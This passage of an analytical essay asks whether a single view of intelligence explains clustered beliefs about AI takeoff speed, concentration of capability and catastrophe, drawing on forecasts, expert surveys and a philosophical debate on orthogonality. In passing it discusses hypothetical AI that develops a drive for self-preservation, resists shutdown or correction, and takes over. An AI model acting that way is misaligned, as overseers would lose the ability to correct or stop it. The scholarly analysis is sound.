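Multiplying probabilities is correct only if each estimate assumes that the earlier premises are true. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) multiplies many factors to reach its low forecast, and considers whether this method would make any forecast low. It adjusts some factors for a world already on course for transformative AI, for instance by raising the risk that war or regulation gets in the way. It also gets about 41 percent for 2100 with the same method, which shows that the method can produce a substantial probability, but not that the adjustments are large enough.

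A common cause can also weaken an argument for catastrophe. Suppose the five premises describe five separate routes to disaster, any one of which would be enough. The chance that at least one is true is 99 percent if they are independent, but only 92 percent with the common cause, because the common cause makes them more likely to all be false. So if one view of intelligence supports several routes, having many of them protects the argument against error less than it seems to.

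These calculations estimate how likely the premises are to be true, whereas surveys show which beliefs people hold together. If people accept all five premises because they read the same persuasive book, we have no reason to raise our estimate from 7.8 to 30 percent. We should raise it only if the view of intelligence is evidence for each premise.

### A model that starts with intelligence

*Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* describes part of Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR), a 2021 project that built a computer model of how disagreements about AI depend on each other. The model takes its view of intelligence from four questions:

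- How hard is it to make an AI slightly more intelligent once it reaches about human level?
- Do further improvements rapidly get harder after that?
- Is there a limit to intelligence not far above human level?
- Does progress in AI depend mainly on how intelligent existing systems are, or on things that intelligence can't speed up, such as physical experiments?

The model's answers to the first two questions combine evidence from human evolution, the brain, human history, machine learning and the history of AI. The model separates whether a claim is true from whether it is relevant. For example, biologists might establish that human intelligence evolved rapidly without settling what this implies about machines.

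The model combines the evidence by multiplying odds. Suppose we start with even odds that intelligence is easy to improve, and we learn three facts that are each twice as likely if it is. The odds become 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 to 1, a probability of 89 percent. This calculation assumes that the facts are independent once we know whether improvement is easy, so it treats ease of improvement as their common cause. If all three facts are the same observation about the brain in different words, we have counted it three times, and the odds should be only 2 to 1, a probability of 67 percent.

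Someone who changed their mind about how hard intelligence is to improve would have to revise several forecasts. In the model, software alone can set off an intelligence explosion if further improvements don't rapidly get harder, no limit lies just above human level, and progress depends mainly on existing intelligence. If improvements near human level are hard, AI probably needs many more breakthroughs, so the last one is less likely to cause a sudden jump. Ease of improvement also affects the forecast of economic growth. The speed of progress and any sudden jumps in turn affect whether a few projects end up with most of the capability.

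But in the model, not everything depends on that one belief. An explosion could also come from AI designing and building more hardware, which would multiply the number of AI systems even if none got smarter. The number of leading projects also depends on the cost of entering the race and how easily projects can trade code.

MTAIR shows how one view of intelligence could produce the whole cluster, but its builders chose the connections, and the arrows in their diagrams show which claims are evidence for which others, not what causes people to believe them. Their one suggestive example is a disagreement about human evolution. Yudkowsky thinks human intelligence rose enormously without a matching increase in the evolutionary pressure for it, which suggests that intelligence is easy to improve. Christiano thinks evolution only started selecting strongly for the relevant abilities late, so the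 rapid rise is much weaker evidence of this. The two men's forecasts differ as we would expect from these beliefs, but someone who already expected a sudden takeoff might also interpret evolution to fit.

A 2019 map of disagreements about AI alignment has a different structure. It covers whether the first general AI will behave like a single agent pursuing goals, whether one integrated system works better than many specialized ones, whether there will be a sudden jump before or after human level, and whether current methods can get there. Beliefs about agency matter most in deciding whether to worry about a superintelligence that resists correction or about small problems that gradually build up. The map omits some premises because researchers seldom dispute them, including the claim that an intelligent AI could have almost any goal. The two diagrams of this debate put different beliefs near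 the base, which is a reason not to treat either as evidence of a common cause.

### People who accept only part of the cluster

Some people expect very powerful general AI but reject the idea of a sudden jump or a single winner. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* summarizes the positions of three participants in the debate and a generic skeptic. The table restates these positions as yes-or-no answers.

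| | Skeptic | Hanson | Christiano | Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will the world economy come to double within months or faster? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Will there be an intelligence explosion? | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Will AI jump suddenly without self-improvement? | No | No | No | Yes |
| Will a few projects hold most of the capability? | No | No | No | Yes |

These answers show that people can accept some of the four beliefs without the others. But each person in the table accepts everything that the person to the left accepts, and Hanson and Christiano each add one belief. We would expect this pattern if people differed along a single scale, such as how strong they think the returns to intelligence are, and some beliefs required a higher position on it than others. Only five of the sixteen possible combinations of answers fit such a scale, and each of the four people has one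 of those five.

Four people are very little evidence, though, especially since the project's builders chose them to illustrate the range of opinion. Part of the pattern is also built into MTAIR, which assumes that an intelligence explosion would make the economy grow explosively. Byrnes fits the pattern least well, since he expects a sudden jump whether or not self-improvement speeds up.

Christiano's and Hanson's views show that believing in powerful general intelligence is not sufficient to make someone accept the whole cluster. But it could still be a common cause of the other beliefs if it makes each of them more likely. In the example with five premises, if people's beliefs followed the same probabilities, 41 percent of those who held the view of intelligence would still reject at least one premise. To refute a contributing cause, we would have to find that people who held the view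 were no more likely than others to accept each belief.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, is a more recent example of partial acceptance. It treats AI at or beyond human level as a serious danger but assumes that progress will be roughly continuous. It notes that performance on particular tasks has sometimes jumped but general capability rarely has. The strongest argument it discusses for a future jump is that some abilities may appear only above a threshold. For example, asking models to reason step by step began to help only once they were large enough. But it describes the specific proposals for how a large jump might happen as unlikely.

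Beliefs can also change separately over time. The 2019 map reports that support for a sudden jump had apparently fallen significantly in the AI safety community over the previous few years, and attributes this to writing by Christiano and Katja Grace. Its makers could not tell whether existing members had changed their minds or new members had different views. Either way, many people considered AI dangerous without expecting a sudden jump, so their worry did not depend on that belief.

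### Tools and agents

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 AI experts. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly researchers who had published at a leading machine learning conference, and about 10 percent responded. The respondents rated their agreement with nine statements, and Field found two groups of beliefs.

People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to agree that future AI would have no goals of its own, that we could always turn it off, and that people overstate catastrophic risks. People who saw it as an uncontrollable agent tended to expect advanced AI to develop a drive for self-preservation, and they wanted technical researchers to be concerned about catastrophe.

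These beliefs do cluster, but that doesn't show that a view about the returns to intelligence explains why. None of the nine statements was about how much intelligence improves performance, how easily AI improves itself, or how much power intelligence brings. Someone could believe that AI will have its own goals and still think it will be too weak to achieve them. Some of the statements may also be correlated because one implies another. For example, an AI with no goals has no reason to resist when people turn it off.

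Other correlations between beliefs could arise from who people work with. On a five-point scale, safety researchers gave an average rating of 1.57 to the claim that people overstate catastrophic risks, while industry professionals gave it 3.57. Any two statements on which these professions disagree will be correlated across the whole sample, even if they are unrelated within each profession. The sample also included only about ten safety researchers, most of them from the same Cambridge fellowship that supported Field's work.

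Field found that people who knew more terms from the safety literature tended to worry more, and suggested that unfamiliarity might explain some of the skepticism. But people who already worry about AI have more reason to read that literature. When Field gave participants short articles on the subject, their opinions hardly changed. This is evidence against the idea that a single article can shift the whole cluster of beliefs, but it is little evidence about the effect of years of reading or working with people who share the same views.

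### Eleven skeptics and eleven worried experts

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* reports a 2023 project in which Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues asked people who disagreed strongly about AI to find out why. Nine of the 11 skeptics were superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events. The 11 concerned participants were experts recommended by the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and by people in the effective altruism movement. Over eight weeks, the two groups read each other's arguments, made forecasts and held discussions.

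| Median forecast | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| AI outperforms people in over 95 percent of economically relevant fields of thinking by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| World economy grows more than 15 percent in some year before 2070 | 2% | 43% |
| Year in which AI displaces people as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 (at the end of the project) | 0.12% | 20% |

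Both groups expect machines to become very capable, but they disagree about what happens afterwards. Many skeptics thought that the last few percent of tasks might be very important, that robots would improve slowly, and that companies would take a long time to adopt AI. The concerned participants gave more weight to what happened to other large mammals after people arrived. That comparison makes sense only if intelligence brings a great deal of power, so the disagreement is partly about power returns. One participant's list of the skeptics' best arguments included the possibility that intelligence is not enough without data, energy and robot bodies.

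Rosenberg and colleagues identified four main sources of disagreement, and only two are mostly about intelligence: how long AI will take to far surpass people in every relevant field, and whether killing everyone would still be difficult for such an AI. The other two are how often AI will develop dangerous goals and how well society will respond. The concerned participants could therefore agree completely with the skeptics about what intelligence can do and still give a much higher probability of catastrophe.

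The groups also reasoned differently about subjects other than AI. The skeptics distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps, and thought several unlikely things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out. The concerned participants gave such arguments more weight. Some of them argued instead that several things would have to go right for humanity to survive. A person's attitude to long arguments could therefore be the common cause of the beliefs in the cluster, since the case for each one has many steps.

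Both groups put more trust in people who reasoned like them. The skeptics said their forecasts would change most if superforecasters became more worried, and the concerned participants said theirs would change most if well-known alignment researchers became less worried. The median skeptic's forecast would not have changed if those researchers became less worried. Rosenberg and colleagues think the participants mostly treated a change of mind as a sign of new evidence, rather than saying they would copy their peers. Even so, people who trust the same experts will often change several beliefs together, and a survey could mistake this for the effect of a shared view of intelligence.

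The way the study chose its participants also makes beliefs look more connected than they are. Even if two premises are unrelated in the general population, a study that recruits only people who accept both or neither will find a perfect correlation between them. Rosenberg and colleagues chose people with extreme views to understand the disagreement. Their results are useful for finding its possible causes, but not for estimating how strongly the beliefs go together among people in general.

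The groups were much closer when they considered a longer period and a wider range of harms. The skeptics gave a 30 percent chance of at least one very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years, and the concerned participants gave 40 percent. These outcomes included extinction, the loss of half the population and a severe fall in well-being. The main forecast counted only extinction or an almost total and permanent collapse. A world in which AI took control but kept billions of people comfortable would not have counted, so the study provides little evidence about beliefs in gradual disempowerment.

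### Worry without a shared scenario

*Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, summarizes a survey by Carlier, Clarke and Schuett of people who work on AI safety and governance. The median respondent gave about a 10 percent chance of an AI catastrophe, but answers ranged from 0.1 to 100 percent.

Respondents also rated five ways it could happen: a sudden superintelligence, the crisis in which influence-seeking systems turn against people, Christiano's gradual failure through measurable targets, a war that AI provokes, and deliberate misuse. On average, they rated the five about equally likely, and "something else" more likely than any of them. People in government were slightly more concerned about war and misuse, and people in technology about technical failures.

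If everyone in the field worried because they expected a sudden superintelligence, that scenario should have come out well ahead. There could still be a common cause, because a strong belief in what intelligence can achieve might make someone take all five scenarios seriously. The averages also don't show how individuals answered. If half the respondents gave a scenario 20 percent and the other half gave it nothing, the average would be the same as if everyone had given it 10 percent. To look for a common cause, we would need to know whether the same people rated several scenarios highly.

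### Two meanings of "intelligence"

A single view of intelligence can explain the cluster only if people mean the same thing by the word throughout. The philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the standard case for AI catastrophe uses two meanings. They state it as follows:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and people could not control it.
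2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals. (Philosophers call this the orthogonality thesis.)
3. So superintelligent AI could destroy humanity.

Müller and Cannon argue that the first premise is about general intelligence, meaning more of what people have, while the second is about instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good ways of reaching a given goal. If both premises are about general intelligence, the second looks doubtful, because people can think about their goals and change them, and a superintelligence should be even better at this. If both are about instrumental intelligence, the first looks doubtful. A superhuman Go program has instrumental intelligence but has no knowledge of anything outside the game. To become dangerous, it would have to realize that it can't win if someone turns it off, and Müller and Cannon see no reason why an AI that can think that broadly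 would not also question whether winning matters.

They compare a soldier who follows orders with a general who keeps reconsidering what the problem is, and who may decide to lose a battle to win the war. But this example works against them, because the general thinks much more broadly than the soldier and still wants to win the war. Being able to reconsider every step towards a goal doesn't mean someone will give up the goal.

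In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, the mathematician Häggström (2021) replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. Suppose an AI that wants to make as many paperclips as possible considers protecting ecosystems instead. It needs a standard for comparing the two goals, and its current standard is the number of paperclips. Switching would usually mean fewer paperclips, so it keeps its goal. It could also fully understand that killing people causes suffering without caring.

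Häggström accepts that the reply fails if three claims about morality are all true: there are objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent being can discover them, and anyone who knows them must act on them. He doubts that all three are true. Even if they are, morality might not require people to survive. If only the total amount of pleasure mattered, an AI might replace us with something that experienced more of it.

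The reply assumes that the AI starts with a stable final goal, and Häggström partly concedes that this is a gap. People may not have such a goal, and an AI that learned from human writing might likewise have a mixture of conflicting aims. It could then change its mind after reflection, which would make its behavior harder to predict but wouldn't guarantee that it ended up caring about us.

Müller and Cannon help separate the belief that intelligence brings enormous power from the belief that AI will use that power against people, but they don't refute the argument for catastrophe. People often combine the two beliefs, but the first doesn't imply the second, so the fast takeover view also needs a belief about AI's goals. Some slower arguments don't need the orthogonality thesis, because in them people lose control even though each AI faithfully does what its user wants.

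### Is thinking the main bottleneck?

Another essay makes the strongest case that one view of intelligence underlies the disagreement. It starts from a different double meaning of "intelligence", which can refer to an individual's mental abilities, such as memory and reasoning, or to the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Mental abilities help people achieve goals, but they aren't enough on their own to build a skyscraper.

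If intelligence means the ability to achieve goals, then more intelligence brings more power by definition, but if it means mental ability, the same statement is a claim about the world that could be false. Someone who switches between the two meanings may think the claim needs no evidence. This could help explain why strong power returns seem obvious to some people and implausible to others.

The essay then compares two models of economic growth. In what we can call the cognition model, human thinking is by far the main limit on technological progress. Once machines surpass people in enough mental abilities, the limit disappears and the economy may double within months or weeks. In the tools model, human thinking is one limit among many, along with energy, factories, materials and scientific instruments. Progress already leads to more progress, because people use each generation of tools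 to make the next, but this happens across the whole economy. In this model, even machines that surpassed every human mental ability would not cause explosive growth.

The essay places Good, Yudkowsky and Bostrom near the cognition model and Chollet near the tools model. Hanson and Drexler fit neither very well. Like supporters of the tools model, they expect progress to come from a large network of systems, but they also think progress could become explosively fast. A single scale from the cognition model to the tools model therefore doesn't capture whether progress depends on one system or many.

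The essay's author prefers the tools model, partly because people have become more powerful through better tools rather than better brains, a point Narayanan and Kapoor also make. Computers have surpassed people at some mental tasks for decades, yet world economic growth fell from more than 5 percent a year in the 1960s to about 3 percent in the 2010s. Many important machines, such as electric motors, already run close to their maximum efficiency.

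The growth figures, like Jones's example of computers in economics, are weak evidence about machines that can do nearly everything, because people may remain the bottleneck until such machines exist. Slower population growth may also explain some of the economic slowdown. The argument from tools, like Grace's comparison of Alice and Bob, can support either side, because AI systems could use the same tools and knowledge.

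According to the essay, people who disagree about how much thinking limits growth also tend to disagree about how soon machines will surpass the human abilities that matter most for growth. Supporters of the cognition model expect this to happen quite suddenly, while supporters of the tools model expect it to take many decades or even centuries. Recent evidence favors different sides on the two questions. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose steeply within about a year, which is hard to reconcile with a timeline of many decades or centuries. But most executives in the 2026 survey had seen no effect on their firm's productivity, as supporters of the tools model would expect at this stage. Someone could reasonably conclude that AI will soon match people at most mental work but that the economy will still take years to change.

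### How to test for a common cause

A better survey would include separate questions about task returns, reinvestment returns and power returns, followed by questions about takeoff speed, the number of leaders and the risk of catastrophe. Researchers could then check whether the forecasts were still correlated among people who gave the same answers about returns. The survey would also need to cover whose judgment people trust, how much weight they give to long theoretical arguments, and how likely they think other disasters are, since these could also explain the correlation.

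Even then, survey questions that measure people's view of intelligence badly could hide a real common cause. Suppose people's beliefs follow the pattern in the example with five premises, so that the correlation between any two beliefs is about 0.38. If the survey sorts everyone correctly by their view of intelligence, the correlation within each group is zero. If it puts a fifth of them in the wrong group, the correlations are still 0.34 among people it records as holding the view and 0.24 among the rest. A researcher might then conclude that the view of intelligence explains very little of the correlation, even though it explains all of it.
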